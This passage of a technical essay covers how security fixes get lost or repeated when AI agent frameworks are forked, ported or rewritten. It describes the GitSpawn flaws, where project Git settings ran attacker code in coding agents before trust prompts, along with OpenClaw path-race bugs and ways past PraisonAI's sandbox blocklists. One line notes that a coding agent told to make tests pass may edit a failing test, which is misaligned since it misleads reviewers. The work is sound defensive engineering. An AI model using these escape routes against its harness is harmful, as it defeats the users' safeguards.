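| A file name with an accent | Deny | Allow | Did the original refuse it on purpose? |

When the two versions differ, the original may be the one that is wrong. In the last row, for example, it may have had a bug that kept people from using their own files. Each difference involves a rule that nobody stated, so someone who understands the guarantee has to determine what the rule should be. That rule then goes into the list of guarantees, and the input becomes a permanent test. In the second row, both versions allow the call, so a developer who compared only the decisions would have missed the problem.

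The method also works between two versions of the same port. A test that ran a command in a folder outside the session and tried to write a harmless file there would probably have given different results before and after Codex's May 4 change. Comparing the Rust and original TypeScript versions on Linux would have been less useful, because the TypeScript version had no sandbox there and would also have allowed the write.

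The comparison matters even more when a language model does the translating, because a model can produce a port faster than anyone can read it, and reviewers are tempted to skim code that looks like the original. The developers should take the tests' expected results from runs of the original. If the model that wrote the port also writes the expected results, it could repeat the same misunderstanding in both.

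### When both versions make the same mistake

Differential testing finds only disagreements, so it misses mistakes that both versions share. Both LangChain editions failed to escape the reserved key, so comparing them would have shown no difference, and neither would comparing the defaults of the TypeScript and Python kits. This problem also affects independently written code, because separate teams make some of the same mistakes.

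A developer therefore needs some tests whose expected results don't come from either version. The protocol's specification already supplied one for the MCP kits, in which a local server running with its default settings should refuse a harmless request labelled as coming from an unknown website. For a guarantee without a specification, the expected result has to come from the wording in the inventory. For example, "File tools write only inside the workspace" means that a write to `/work-old` should fail, even if the original and the port both allow it.

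## Rewriting an agent framework from scratch

While someone porting a framework translates its protections even without understanding them, someone rewriting it works mostly from its visible behavior, as shown in the manual or a running copy. A protection that developers added after an incident is hard to notice this way because it does nothing in normal use. Even a rewriter who reads the old code may mistake the protection for a needless complication, since the reason for it is in an advisory or an old commit message.

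A coding agent's start screen might show the current branch and the number of changed files. The simplest way to get this information is to run Git as soon as the user opens the folder. If the original framework waited until the user had agreed to trust the folder, a rewriter who noticed the delay would probably mistake it for a slow start and see its removal as an improvement.

### GitSpawn

Git reads some of its settings from the project folder, and a few of these name a program for Git to start during routine work, for example to find changed files faster. Git's developers consider this a feature. *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, a post by grith, a company that sells a security product for agents, reports that the researcher Justin Steven published a warning about it in 2022 and noted that they had no plans to change it. Every program that runs Git in a stranger's folder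 therefore needs its own protection against these settings.

The makers of code editors learned this first. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-34528* (2021) describes a flaw in VS Code before version 1.59.0 that made it unsafe to use Git in an untrusted folder. In December 2021 Microsoft disclosed another, CVE-2021-43891, which affected versions before 1.63.1. Paddo's blog post *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026) explains that from then on, VS Code ran no Git operations until the user trusted the folder. The security company Sonar demonstrated the same problem in JetBrains' editors and GitHub's Atom, and JetBrains fixed it but GitHub did not.

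On September 1, 2026, the security company Manifold reported eight flaws, which it calls GitSpawn, in seven command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, goose, Grok Build, Hermes and Qwen Code. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the agents ran Git in the background to check the current branch and changed files, without overriding the project's own Git settings. Those settings could make Git run a program chosen by an attacker, with the user's permissions.

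The sandbox and the approval prompt didn't help because they covered commands the model requested, and here the framework itself had started Git. In Claude Code and Hermes, the program could run before the user answered the trust prompt, and in Qwen Code it could run before the user logged in.

The flaw is harder to exploit because an ordinary clone doesn't copy these settings. The folder has to arrive with its Git data already inside, for instance in an archive or on a shared drive. Developers receive projects this way from clients and colleagues, but less often than they clone them.

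GitSpawn is evidence that a published lesson isn't automatically applied in new programs with the same function. This is slightly broader than a finding about rewrites, because the seven agents aren't rewrites of VS Code, and Qwen Code is a fork of Gemini CLI. Vulners' *CVE-2026-44465* describes the same flaw in the Zed editor, NVD's *CVE-2026-49959 Detail* describes a close relative in a web interface for Hermes, and Corgea's *GitHub Copilot CLI* describes another in GitHub's agent. It isn't known how many of these teams had heard of the VS Code fix and how many hadn't thought of it when they added a status line.

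### How the vendors responded

Manifold sent its reports between June 26 and July 20, 2026, and retested the unfixed agents on September 1.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at start-up | Closed the report as a duplicate of one from the same day | Fixed by version 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review | Closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Open in 2.1.252 on September 1, with a trust check in place by October 30 |
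| Codex | Published three CVEs | Command-line version fixed in 0.131.0, desktop versions also fixed |
| Cursor | Closed the report as a duplicate | Fixed, with no advisory that paddo could find |
| goose | Acknowledged the report | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Grok Build | Closed the report as a duplicate of one it had earlier closed as "informative" | Open in 1.0.13 on September 1 |
| Hermes | Did not respond to six messages through five channels | Open in 0.21.0 on September 1, fixed since in the code |
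| Qwen Code | Accepted the report | Open in 0.22.3 on September 1 |

VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* names the commit with the fix but doesn't list a fixed version, so Hermes users should check that their copy includes that commit. There are no later public tests of Grok Build or Qwen Code.

Vendors closed five of the eight reports as duplicates, so several people had found these flaws at about the same time, and attackers presumably could have found them too. Closing a report as a duplicate also doesn't mean the flaw has been fixed. xAI had closed the first report of the flaw in its agent, Grok Build, as merely informative, and the agent was still vulnerable two months later.

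OpenAI was the most open about the problem. In its record, *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), it identifies the setting Codex failed to disable and admits that the program ran outside the sandbox. However, paddo found none of the three CVEs among the security advisories in Codex's own repository. Anyone maintaining a derivative who checked only those advisories would have missed all three.

### How the flaw came back in Claude Code

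Anthropic has repaired Claude Code's handling of Git settings at least four times. In September 2025 it fixed a start-up command that Claude Code built partly from text in the project's Git settings, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59041* (2025). Version 2.0.34, released that November, stopped running one Git command before the trust prompt. Yaniv Nizry, a researcher at Sonar, then found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the prompt, one of which could start an outside program through different settings. Nizry reports in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that Anthropic had fixed this by mid-December, in version 2.0.71, and had moved the dangerous operations to after the prompt.

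Yet Manifold found the original start-up flaw again in version 2.1.193, released on June 25, 2026. Anthropic fixed it within days. The published accounts don't explain how it came back.

The second flaw was in a newer Claude Code command that sends a project to a cloud service for review. Anthropic added it in version 2.1.111, after the December repair. Manifold found that this command left a dangerous Git setting in force, again before the trust prompt. According to Anthropic's October 30 changelog, the command now checks trust before running Git when used inside a session, as it already did when started from the command line. Anthropic doesn't mention GitSpawn in the entry, but this change should close the second path.

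### Cleaning settings or waiting for trust

According to paddo, Anthropic had chosen the weaker kind of fix. Claude Code disabled dangerous settings at each call site, so anyone who added a feature that used Git had to remember to do the same. This approach also needs a complete list of dangerous settings. OpenAI's three CVEs each concern a different setting, and Git has other dangerous ones. A trust gate, which lets nothing run until the user trusts the folder, doesn't need such a list. If Claude Code had sent every Git call through one gate, the gate would have covered the review command from its first release.

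A gate can have the same weakness if developers add it one call at a time. Version 2.0.34 made one Git command wait for the trust prompt but left five others running before it. Zed had a restricted mode for untrusted folders, but before version 0.227.1 a project's Git settings could still start a program in that mode. Only one function in the framework should be able to start Git, and the gate has to be inside that function.

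A trust check also stops protecting users once they accept it, and most will, because they opened the folder to work in it. Datadog Security Labs found that once a user trusts a project, Codex can start an MCP server that the project specifies before the user types anything. Hooks, by contrast, get a second review. Claude Code mostly skips the trust check in non-interactive runs.

Disabling dangerous settings still helps in these cases. After the disclosure, paddo ran Claude Code 2.1.259 non-interactively in an untrusted folder, with a harmless helper program that would leave a mark if it ran. The helper left no mark, although Git did start it when paddo ran Git directly. Since the trust check normally doesn't apply to non-interactive runs, the protection presumably came from disabling the settings. grith found text for disabling several of these settings in versions 2.1.263 to 2.1.266 and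 concluded that Claude Code uses it on every Git call. That conclusion goes a little too far, because finding the text shows only that some part of the code uses it, or once did.

A rewrite should therefore use the same function to refuse to start Git before the user trusts the folder and to disable the dangerous settings afterwards. Git's own optional protection from 2022 doesn't replace these checks. It stops Git from using a repository hidden inside another project, which was the problem in GitHub's agent, but in grith's test it didn't stop the GitSpawn flaw, where the settings belong to the project itself.

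### The same mistake without shared code

A vulnerability variant is the same underlying mistake in different code. To find out how common variants are, Dong and colleagues collected 251 vulnerabilities that had become public since January 2024 in 18 AI infrastructure projects. For 232 of them, the public record explained how the flaw worked. The researchers grouped these by what the code was for and what kind of mistake it contained. Some of the strongest patterns were:

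| Pattern | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests can use up a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
| Users can get around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| The server fetches any address a user gives it | 11 | 7 |
| Loading a model file can run instructions inside it | 9 | 5 |

These four patterns cover about a fifth of the 232 cases. The counts alone can't rule out copying, which happened among the serving frameworks in the ShadowMQ case. A pair of projects that the researchers traced through the code is better evidence than the counts.

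LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift are tools for training an existing model further. Both let a user choose an adapter, a small file that modifies the model. LLaMA-Factory loaded this file with a function that could also run instructions hidden in it (CVE-2025-53002). The web interface of ms-swift built a command that started a separate program, which loaded the file in the same unsafe way. Neither a search for copied code nor a tool that follows function calls from the interface to the loader would have found this flaw.

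Variants also occur within a single project. Dong and colleagues found more than 17 variants of one kind in llama_index, a framework for connecting models to data. Separate modules for different databases all inserted outside text into database commands.

The researchers then built a detector, InfraScope, which starts from a known vulnerability and looks for variants in other projects. One language-model agent works out what made the flaw possible and divides the project being searched into parts by function. A second inspects the parts that do the same job as the flawed code and keeps notes on what it has ruled out. A third checks each suspected flaw against the code and tries to demonstrate it. Given 8 known vulnerabilities and 20 projects, InfraScope reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real.

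The detector's precision was 77%, which is good enough to be worth a developer's time, but precision doesn't measure how many variants the detector missed. Claude Code, given the same known vulnerabilities, found about 4% more real flaws but used over seven times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). Developers and attackers can therefore both do much of the same work by giving a general coding agent an old advisory and a new codebase.

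### Why separate teams fail alike

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and choosing each answer by a vote among the versions. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

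Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 programs from one specification, which described how an imaginary antimissile system should decide whether to launch. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. On some inputs, as many as eight failed. In a 1990 paper with Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that some of the students had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

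A team that rewrites a framework should therefore expect to repeat some of the original's flaws, especially where the problem is hard or the obvious solution is wrong. It probably won't repeat all of them, since even the worst inputs made fewer than a third of the 27 programs fail. The experiment is only indirect evidence about security, because it counted ordinary errors on random inputs, whereas an attacker looks for the rare input that fails. The students also had a specification that told them what the program had to do in every case, which most people who rewrite agent frameworks lack.

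Many teams now write code with the same few language models, which may make their mistakes more alike. A 1986 experiment can't settle that.

### What a rewrite can improve

Repairing a weak design can be harder than starting again. Pirch and colleagues describe adding security to an existing agent as difficult and error-prone. They sort OpenClaw-style agents into groups, three of which represent ways to avoid this problem.

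IronClaw and Nanobot are rewrites with their own agent cores, while NemoClaw wraps an existing agent. IronClaw's developers give up some features and flexibility for stronger isolation. Nanobot's developers try to keep the code small enough for people to read and understand.

A rewrite can avoid a group of flaws by leaving out the feature that causes them. About a quarter of OpenClaw's advisories concern incoming chat messages, and an assistant that supports only one chat service has far less of this code to get wrong. A rewrite can also put a check in one shared place from the start, whereas OpenClaw's developers would have to move it there from fifteen places.

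A wrapper can do neither, but it keeps the original's features and, if its developers don't modify the agent inside, its security fixes. It limits the damage from flaws in the agent without removing them. For example, if the agent mistakes a stranger for its owner, the stranger can still do everything the wrapper permits.

Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw and found that several protections failed even against an attacker with modest abilities. All four agents put trusted instructions and untrusted content in the same model context. They also enforced file access limits at the same privilege level as the code that handles input, so an attacker who took over that code could interfere with the limits. Operating systems have long kept trusted and untrusted parts separate, and the researchers think similar techniques would fix many of the problems they found.

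The study covers one agent of each type, chosen by GitHub stars, so it can't show whether rewrites are generally safer than wrappers. It does show that an agent whose developers put security first can have the same basic weaknesses as the one they wanted to improve on. These two weaknesses are in the overall design, which the newer agents largely share with OpenClaw. A smaller codebase is easier to check, as Pirch and colleagues say of agents like Nanobot, but it doesn't isolate anything by itself.

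### When a model writes the new version

Language models have made rewrites much cheaper. In February 2026 Cloudflare announced vinext, a new implementation of most of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. One engineer directed a model to write it in about a week, for roughly $1,100 in usage costs. Cloudflare partly credited Next.js's detailed documentation and large test suite, and warned that vinext was experimental and had not yet handled much real traffic. Within days Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of Vercel, which develops Next.js, said his company had reported seven security flaws in vinext, two of them critical.

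Flaws are unsurprising in week-old experimental software, and Rauch was talking about a competitor. But having a model rewrite a program until the tests pass has a weakness that also affects agent frameworks. Tests mostly cover what a program should do, so the model will reproduce the features but is less likely to reproduce the program's refusal of an action if no test covers it.

An earlier Cloudflare project shows that knowing about a requirement isn't enough either. In 2025 the company published a library for OAuth, a standard that lets people give one service access to their account on another. Claude wrote most of it, and Cloudflare's engineers reviewed the code with particular attention to security. But the library didn't properly check that it was sending the user back to an address registered in advance (CVE-2025-4143), which is one of the best-known requirements in OAuth. The library's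 author wrote in the advisory that he knew the requirement well and had thought about it a lot while designing the library, but forgot to make sure the check was in the code.

### Turning advisories into requirements

The team should collect these lessons before it writes any code, and put them in a form that a test can check.

1. List what the new framework will do, in plain words. It might open project folders, run commands, install add-ons, receive messages and fetch web pages.
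2. For each function, find other programs that do the same thing, whatever their language or age. For opening project folders, these include code editors. The most useful warnings about GitSpawn were more than four years old and had nothing to do with AI.
3. Read the advisories for the original and for these programs, together with the code that fixed each flaw and any report by the people who found it. The official record is often too short. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-43891 (GCVE-0-2021-43891)* (2021), a copy of the record for the VS Code flaw, calls it a "Remote Code Execution Vulnerability" and doesn't mention Git. Release notes may be no better, since paddo found nothing about Git or the trust prompt in Anthropic's notes for the versions with the first repairs.
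4. Write down what must never happen, in terms broad enough to cover the next variant.
5. Write a test for each requirement, and run it on a program without the protection to confirm that it fails there. Without such a control, a test that can't detect anything looks the same as a success.

The fourth step takes the most judgment. A requirement that only repeats the original fix will miss variants, while one like "handle untrusted input safely" gives a programmer nothing to build and a tester nothing to check. These examples are somewhere in between:

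| Known flaw | Too narrow | Requirement for the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code ran Git in untrusted folders (CVE-2021-43891) | Don't check for changed files before the trust prompt | Nothing in a project folder can make a program start until the user trusts the folder |
| Claude Code built a command from a Git setting (CVE-2025-59041) | Clean up the email address | Never insert text from a project into a shell command, but pass it as a separate value |
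| OpenClaw recognized senders by names they could change | Stop matching Telegram usernames | Identify senders only by an identifier that the service guarantees to be permanent |
| LLaMA-Factory loaded adapter files unsafely (CVE-2025-53002) | Check the file chosen in the web interface | Load model files only in a format that can't contain instructions, including in programs that the framework starts |

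The last requirement would have covered ms-swift as well, because it applies to the programs the framework starts. The first requirement would have covered all eight GitSpawn flaws, Cursor's automatic tasks, and the setup command that ran before its trust prompt. But the first requirement doesn't apply to folders the user already trusts, so the list needs another requirement for those.

The list will have fewer entries than there are advisories. For example, the 13 OpenClaw advisories on changeable sender names all lead to the one requirement in the table. As with a fork, the team should also record why any advisory not covered by the list doesn't apply.

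If a model writes the code, it should receive the requirements along with the feature list. Someone should then check that the code implements each requirement, a step the OAuth library's author missed. A comment beside that code should name the advisory, so that the next person to rewrite the framework doesn't mistake it for unnecessary code.

Some requirements will conflict with a feature. For example, if Git can't run until the user trusts the folder, the start screen can't show the branch before then. The designers can leave that line blank until the user answers, which takes almost no work if they decide it at the start. If they wait until dozens of features call Git directly, someone has to find and change every call.

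## Keeping a repaired flaw from returning

Once a fork, port or rewrite contains a repair, the repair still has to survive every later change to the code around it. When a known flaw turns up again, people usually call it a regression, but that word can cover three different events:

| Event | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed repair | A later change deleted or disabled a safeguard that worked | Safe versions lie between two ranges of flawed ones, and a particular commit takes the safeguard out |
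| Incomplete repair | The repair blocked the reported input, but other inputs still got through the same code | The first "repaired" version already fails on a related input |
| Repeated mistake | Different code has the same flaw | The repair is still there and works, but the other code doesn't use it |

When a repaired flaw is reported again, the quickest way to check whether the repair was removed is to run the originally reported input on the version just after the repair and on the current one. If only the current version fails, someone has removed the repair. If neither fails, the repair still works for that input, and the new report must involve another input or another part of the code.

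Outsiders often can't run this comparison or don't know what changed. The start-up flaw in Claude Code, for example, could have returned because its repair was removed or because the repair was incomplete, and Anthropic hasn't published enough to tell which.

### Two missing lines in OpenSSH

OpenSSH, the program most administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely, is a well-documented case of a repair being removed. On July 1, 2024, the security company Qualys disclosed CVE-2024-6387, a flaw that could give an attacker without an account full control of a server. Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024) identifies it as the return of CVE-2006-5051, a flaw reported in 2006. OpenSSH was safe from version 4.4p1 until version 8.5p1 reintroduced the flaw. Qualys found more than 14 million potentially vulnerable servers on the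 internet.

OpenSSH gives each client 120 seconds to log in by default. When the time runs out, the operating system interrupts the server and runs a piece of code called a signal handler. If the server was halfway through reserving memory and the handler also tries to reserve some, the handler can corrupt the server's half-updated memory records. The invariant is therefore that a signal handler calls only functions that are safe during an interruption, which on most Linux systems rules out writing to the system log.

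The safeguard was a condition around the handler's logging call. The compiler included the call only on systems where the developers had marked logging in the handler as safe. On all other systems, the server exited without logging.

OpenSSH's developers write it for their own operating system, OpenBSD, then merge each change into Portable OpenSSH, the version for Linux and other systems. Portable OpenSSH is in effect a permanent port. OpenBSD has had a safe way to log from a signal handler since 2001, so it didn't need the safeguard, which existed only in Portable OpenSSH.

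In October 2020 the OpenSSH developer Damien Miller reorganized the logging code so that each message could include where in the program it came from. The commit, *revised log infrastructure for OpenSSH* (2020), changed seven files. It deleted the old function and its safeguard, and added a new function that always wrote to the log. The safeguard's name, `DO_LOG_SAFE_IN_SIGHAND`, gave some indication of its purpose, but there was no comment beside it about the 2006 flaw or what could happen without the safeguard.

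Miller (2025), in *Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem*, called the bug his mistake. He had lost two lines specific to the portable version while merging a diff of about 500 lines. OpenSSH's developers review nearly all significant changes before committing them, but nobody reviews the changes again when they are merged into the portable version.

Miller answered critics who suspected sabotage by pointing out that a deliberate backdoor would have been more reliable, since this attack takes many hours, makes a lot of noise and seldom works. In *Followup on Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem*, de Raadt (2025) defended keeping two versions, which he said only two people manage. He considered this less risky than scattering thousands of special cases through the main code, and said an occasional error is bound to happen after tens of thousands of commits. That seems right, but a project that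 expects occasional merge errors also needs a way to detect them.

Qualys recommends thorough regression testing. A test that imitated the attack would have been nearly useless here, because it would usually have passed even with the safeguard gone. Testing the invariant is much easier. The developers could build the server with a stand-in for the logging function that reports a failure whenever the signal handler calls it. This test would fail on every run until someone restored the safeguard. It would have to run on Linux, because the call is harmless on OpenBSD.

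An even easier check would be to list the lines found only in the portable version before and after each merge, and have a second person look at any that disappear. The same check suits any fork that merges regularly from its original. A comment might also have made Miller stop at those two lines. Ullrich makes a similar point in *SSH "regreSSHion" Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH* (2024) about old flaws returning when developers add neither a test nor a comment. The smallest version of the repair, in Miller's *Announce* (2024), adds two lines to the logging function.

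Apple's browser Safari, like OpenSSH, lost a repair during a large reorganization of the code. According to Maddie Stone (2022) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, Apple fixed CVE-2022-22620 in 2013 and reintroduced it in 2016. By early 2022 attackers were using it.

### How often repairs fail

Several studies have measured how often repairs go wrong, but they count different things:

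| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Fixes for bugs of all kinds, found after release in four operating systems | 14.8% to 24.4% of sampled fixes were incorrect |
| Li and Paxson | Security fixes in open-source projects | 7% were incomplete, and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way |
| Stone | Previously unknown flaws that attackers used, January to mid-June 2022 | At least 9 of 18 were variants of flaws that developers had already patched |
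| Google | The same, for all of 2022 | 17 of 41 were variants of flaws already reported |

Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), studied bug fixes in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system. They counted a fix as incorrect if it didn't solve the problem or if it caused a new one. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of events, were incorrect most often, at 39%. The OpenSSH flaw and the gap between checking and using a file path also depend on timing. In 27% of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never worked on the affected files before. Someone who has just forked a framework has likewise worked on almost none of its files.

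Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 projects. Its lower failure rates don't mean that security fixes are more reliable than others, because it used different projects and a different definition of failure. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) found that Linux developers still make incomplete security fixes, even though the rules for these are stricter than for ordinary fixes.

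The figures from Stone and from Google's full-year review, which Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild* summarizes, show that attackers exploit poor repairs. They don't show that half of all repairs fail, because they count attacks rather than repairs. Attackers choose which flaws to use, and a variant of a published flaw is easier to find than something new. The counts also include only detected attacks. Stone's "variants" include all three events in the first table, and the Safari flaw is one of them.

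All of these figures date from before language models wrote much of the world's code, so they don't show whether models remove or botch repairs more often than people do.

### One gap in many parts of OpenClaw

OpenClaw's file tools have had a long series of time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, in which a program can swap a folder for a link after the framework has checked a path but before it uses it. At least eight OpenClaw advisories from March to early May 2026 concern this gap. Six of them contain enough detail to classify:

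| Advisory | Operation that still had the gap | Repaired in | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843 | Creating the temporary file at the start of a write | 2026.3.11 | Incomplete repair |
| CVE-2026-32977 | Moving the finished file into place | 2026.3.11 | Incomplete repair |
| CVE-2026-41296 | Reading a file in a remote sandbox | 2026.3.31 | Repeated mistake |
| CVE-2026-41338 | Removing files and creating folders with the patch tool | 2026.3.31 | Repeated mistake |
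| CVE-2026-44112 | Writing a file in an OpenShell sandbox | 2026.4.22 | Repeated mistake |
| CVE-2026-44113 | Reading a file in an OpenShell sandbox | 2026.4.22 | Repeated mistake |

The clearest evidence is for CVE-2026-32977. According to OSV's record of the flaw (2026), the developers had already protected the operations for removing, renaming and creating folders, but that work "did not fully cover" writing. After a last safety check, OpenClaw still moved the finished file to its destination by an ordinary path, which could have changed in the meantime. This seems better described as an incomplete repair than as a repeated mistake because, although writing is a different operation from removing, the same piece of work was supposed to make the whole component safe.

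PT Security's *PT-2026-27155* (2026) describes a gap in how OpenClaw wrote files. OpenClaw first put the new contents in a temporary file and then moved that file into place. The existing guard protected only the move, so the temporary file could end up outside the permitted folder.

The later advisories concern other components. The code that lets OpenClaw run its tools on a remote machine still checked a path and then read the file in a separate step (OSV, CVE-2026-41296, 2026). The title of OSV's record of the patch-tool flaw (2026) refers to operations "bypassing" an existing defense, so the developers already had a solution that this code didn't use. The next two flaws, a writing flaw (OSV, 2026) and a reading flaw (OSV, 2026), were in the code for OpenShell, a separate sandbox system that OpenClaw supports. OpenClaw repaired both in the same release. According to GitLab's *GHSA-gj9q-8w99-mp8j*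 (2026), the code that inspects a script before running it also had the gap, so it could inspect a different file from the one whose location it had approved.

None of these flaws looks like the result of removing an earlier repair, though the version numbers can't prove it. For CVE-2026-44113, OSV's *Time-of-Check/Time-of-Use Race Condition in OpenShell FS Bridge* (2026) lists every version back to 0.1.0 as affected, but gives the version that introduced the flaw as unknown. Databases often list the full range when nobody has checked where a flaw began. Ruling out a removed repair would require reading the history of each function.

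That history would also show what could have prevented the later flaws. If the OpenShell code already existed when the developers made the first repairs in March, a search for similar code should have found it. If they added it afterwards, they needed a test that automatically covered new components. Both OpenShell fixes passed regression tests for their own path before release. Such tests protect well against someone later removing the repair, but they wouldn't reveal the same mistake in another component.

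OpenClaw's developers have since moved their safe file operations into a shared library, *fs-safe*, so that each call site gets the same defense without needing its own checks. Ecosyste.ms' *openclaw/fs-safe* (2026) dates the repository to May 5, 2026, about two weeks after the OpenShell repairs. Developers can still make the same mistake when using the library. Its functions for listing files or testing whether one exists do check the path, but they can't protect what the program does next. A developer who tests whether a file exists and then writes to it by some other means recreates the gap between the check and the write.

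### PraisonAI's blocklists

PraisonAI is an agent framework with a tool that runs Python code. By default, the tool runs the code in a separate process with a reduced set of Python's built-in functions, and rejects code that uses forbidden names. The guarantee is that this code can't run commands on the user's machine.

The first flaw in the series, CVE-2026-34938, became public on April 3, 2026 (NVD, *CVE-2026-34938*, 2026). Untrusted code could supply its own modified string type, and the filter relied on it behaving like an ordinary string. No earlier repair had been published, so this seems to be an original flaw rather than a regression.

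CVE-2026-39888 followed five days later. PraisonAI could also run code directly in its own process, and in that mode it blocked more than 30 names. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39888* (2026) explains that the default mode had a separate list with only 11 of those names. The missing names included the ones an attacker needed to escape the sandbox. The developers had repeated a mistake they had already fixed once in the same framework. If both modes had used one list, the default mode would have had the longer one from the start.

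At the end of May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-47392* (2026) described another sandbox escape, which worked despite the repairs for both of these flaws and for a third, CVE-2026-40158. The repairs should be judged by the invariant users rely on, which is that the code can't run commands on the user's machine. By that standard, none of them was complete. Each repair was complete, and each later flaw was new, only under the narrower invariant that the code can't use particular methods.

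Blocklists inside a Python interpreter are prone to this problem because Python objects are linked to one another. A piece of text, a function or an error message is an object with links to others, such as its type or the code that created it. A program can often follow these links to the full set of built-in functions, even if the framework has removed them from the place where programs normally look. The forbidden functions are still in memory because the interpreter needs them for its own work. A blocklist has to name every route to them, and nobody knows them all. Each repair closes the reported route, and a new version of Python or of a library may open another. A program can also assemble a blocked name while it runs, so checking the code beforehand won't find that name.

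The separate process didn't help much, because it had the same rights on the machine as PraisonAI. If the operating system had restricted the process, code that escaped the interpreter would still have been confined. Once someone finds a second way around the same blocklist, developers should probably stop extending it and move the guarantee to a deeper kind of sandbox. They can keep the blocklist as an extra obstacle, but they shouldn't record it in the inventory as what enforces the guarantee.

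### A test for every advisory

A test and a comment protect against later removal of the repair. If the test is stated broadly, it also exposes an incomplete repair. A search finds other places in the code with the same mistake.

**The test should check the invariant.** A test that repeats only the reported input will pass as soon as that input stops working, even if others still work. For OpenClaw's file tools, a better test would check that no file operation reaches outside its permitted folder, even if another program replaces part of the path halfway through. It would run for reading, writing, removing, renaming and creating folders, in every kind of sandbox OpenClaw supports. The list of sandboxes should come from the code, so that new ones are included automatically. A test like this, written in early March, would probably have exposed most of the flaws in the table. The original input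 should still be one of the cases, since it is the only one known to have worked.

Tests for flaws that depend on timing need some support in the code. The fs-safe library has hooks, active only during testing, that let a test make a change between the check and the use. The unsafe timing then occurs on every run rather than only by chance.

As with the tests for a rewrite, the developer should confirm that this test fails when the safeguard is missing. A second person should approve any change to a security test, because a developer in a hurry, or a coding agent told to make all tests pass, may edit a failing test instead of fixing the code.

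**The comment should explain why the safeguard exists.** For OpenSSH, it could have read: "This code can run while the server is interrupted. Logging here is unsafe except on systems marked otherwise. See CVE-2006-5051." It should also name the test. The comment belongs right beside the safeguard, because someone merging 500 lines won't open a separate design document. It should state what would go wrong if the safeguard were removed, because "do not remove" alone leaves the next developer wondering whether the warning still applies.

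After repairing a flaw, the developer writes down what made it possible in general terms, such as "checks a path, then uses it in a separate step", and looks for every other place where the code does this. A text search is enough for a start, but it finds only code that uses the same function names.

*Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading* describes 148 rules for a code scanner, each based on an advisory, a report or something a reviewer found. The scanner checks every proposed change to OpenClaw, so it can catch a returning flaw before a person reviews the code. OpenClaw's developers also want the rules to find flaws closely related to the old ones. They keep the rules narrow because they think a rule with many false alarms is worse than no rule, since people learn to ignore it.

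Narrow rules suit a check that runs on every change, but they will miss more variants than broad ones. A team can use narrow rules for daily work and broader ones, like those of Zhang and colleagues, for an occasional search. Scanning only proposed changes also leaves out old code. OpenClaw's developers can start a full scan manually, and it makes sense to do so right after adding a rule.

Security tests should be in the same repository as the code, because a fork receives only what is in that repository. If the tests are in a private system, the fork gets the safeguards without the tests that protect them. The security tests should run with the same command as the ordinary tests, without needing passwords or the original company's servers. Any test that can't run on a system should be visibly reported as skipped, because a silently skipped test looks like a pass and a fork for Windows might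 skip half of them.

People who copy single files rarely copy the tests too, which is another reason to name the test in the comment. The test cases are valuable to a port even though the test code is of little use. If the developers store the inputs and expected results in a plain data file, a port in any language can read it. The same file can supply inputs for differential testing.

When a fork's developers make a change that causes an inherited test to fail, they may have a good reason to drop the guarantee the test checks. In that case, they should update the list of guarantees before changing the test, so that users can find out what they have lost.

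### Do public tests help attackers?

A test for a security flaw shows where the flaw was and how to detect it. An attacker could use it as a starting point against users of an old version or of a fork without the repair. Forks are often slow to adopt repairs, so the test could remain useful to attackers for months or years.

In open-source software, though, the repair is already public and usually reveals what a test would. Li and Paxson found that attackers who watch public repositories can often learn of a flaw weeks or months before its disclosure. Leaving out the test mostly hinders the maintainers of forks, who need it to check whether their versions are affected.

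The objection is stronger for flaws that are hard to exploit. Someone who knows that OpenSSH's signal handler wrote to the log would still need to do much more work to build a working attack. Qualys published its analysis but withheld its attack program to give people time to update. A test should likewise demonstrate the flaw without doing anything an attacker would want to do. For example, it can show that the handler calls an unsafe function, or that an empty file appears outside a scratch folder.

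Developers can release the repair first and add its test a few weeks later, after telling the maintainers of the larger forks. Until then, no test protects the repair, and people may forget to add one. Putting a named person and a due date in the list of guarantees should make sure the test is added.

The exception is a test that fails on code nobody has repaired yet. A broad test or a full scan can easily find such cases, and publishing it then would give attackers a list of open flaws. The developers should keep those results private until they have released the repairs, then add the cases to the public tests.

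## Enforcing and testing the guarantees in the new code

A test can reveal that a condition a guarantee depends on no longer holds, but something else has to keep that condition true while the framework runs. That can be the operating system, the compiler, a check in the framework, or a developer who has read the documentation.

### Seven ways to make an invariant explicit

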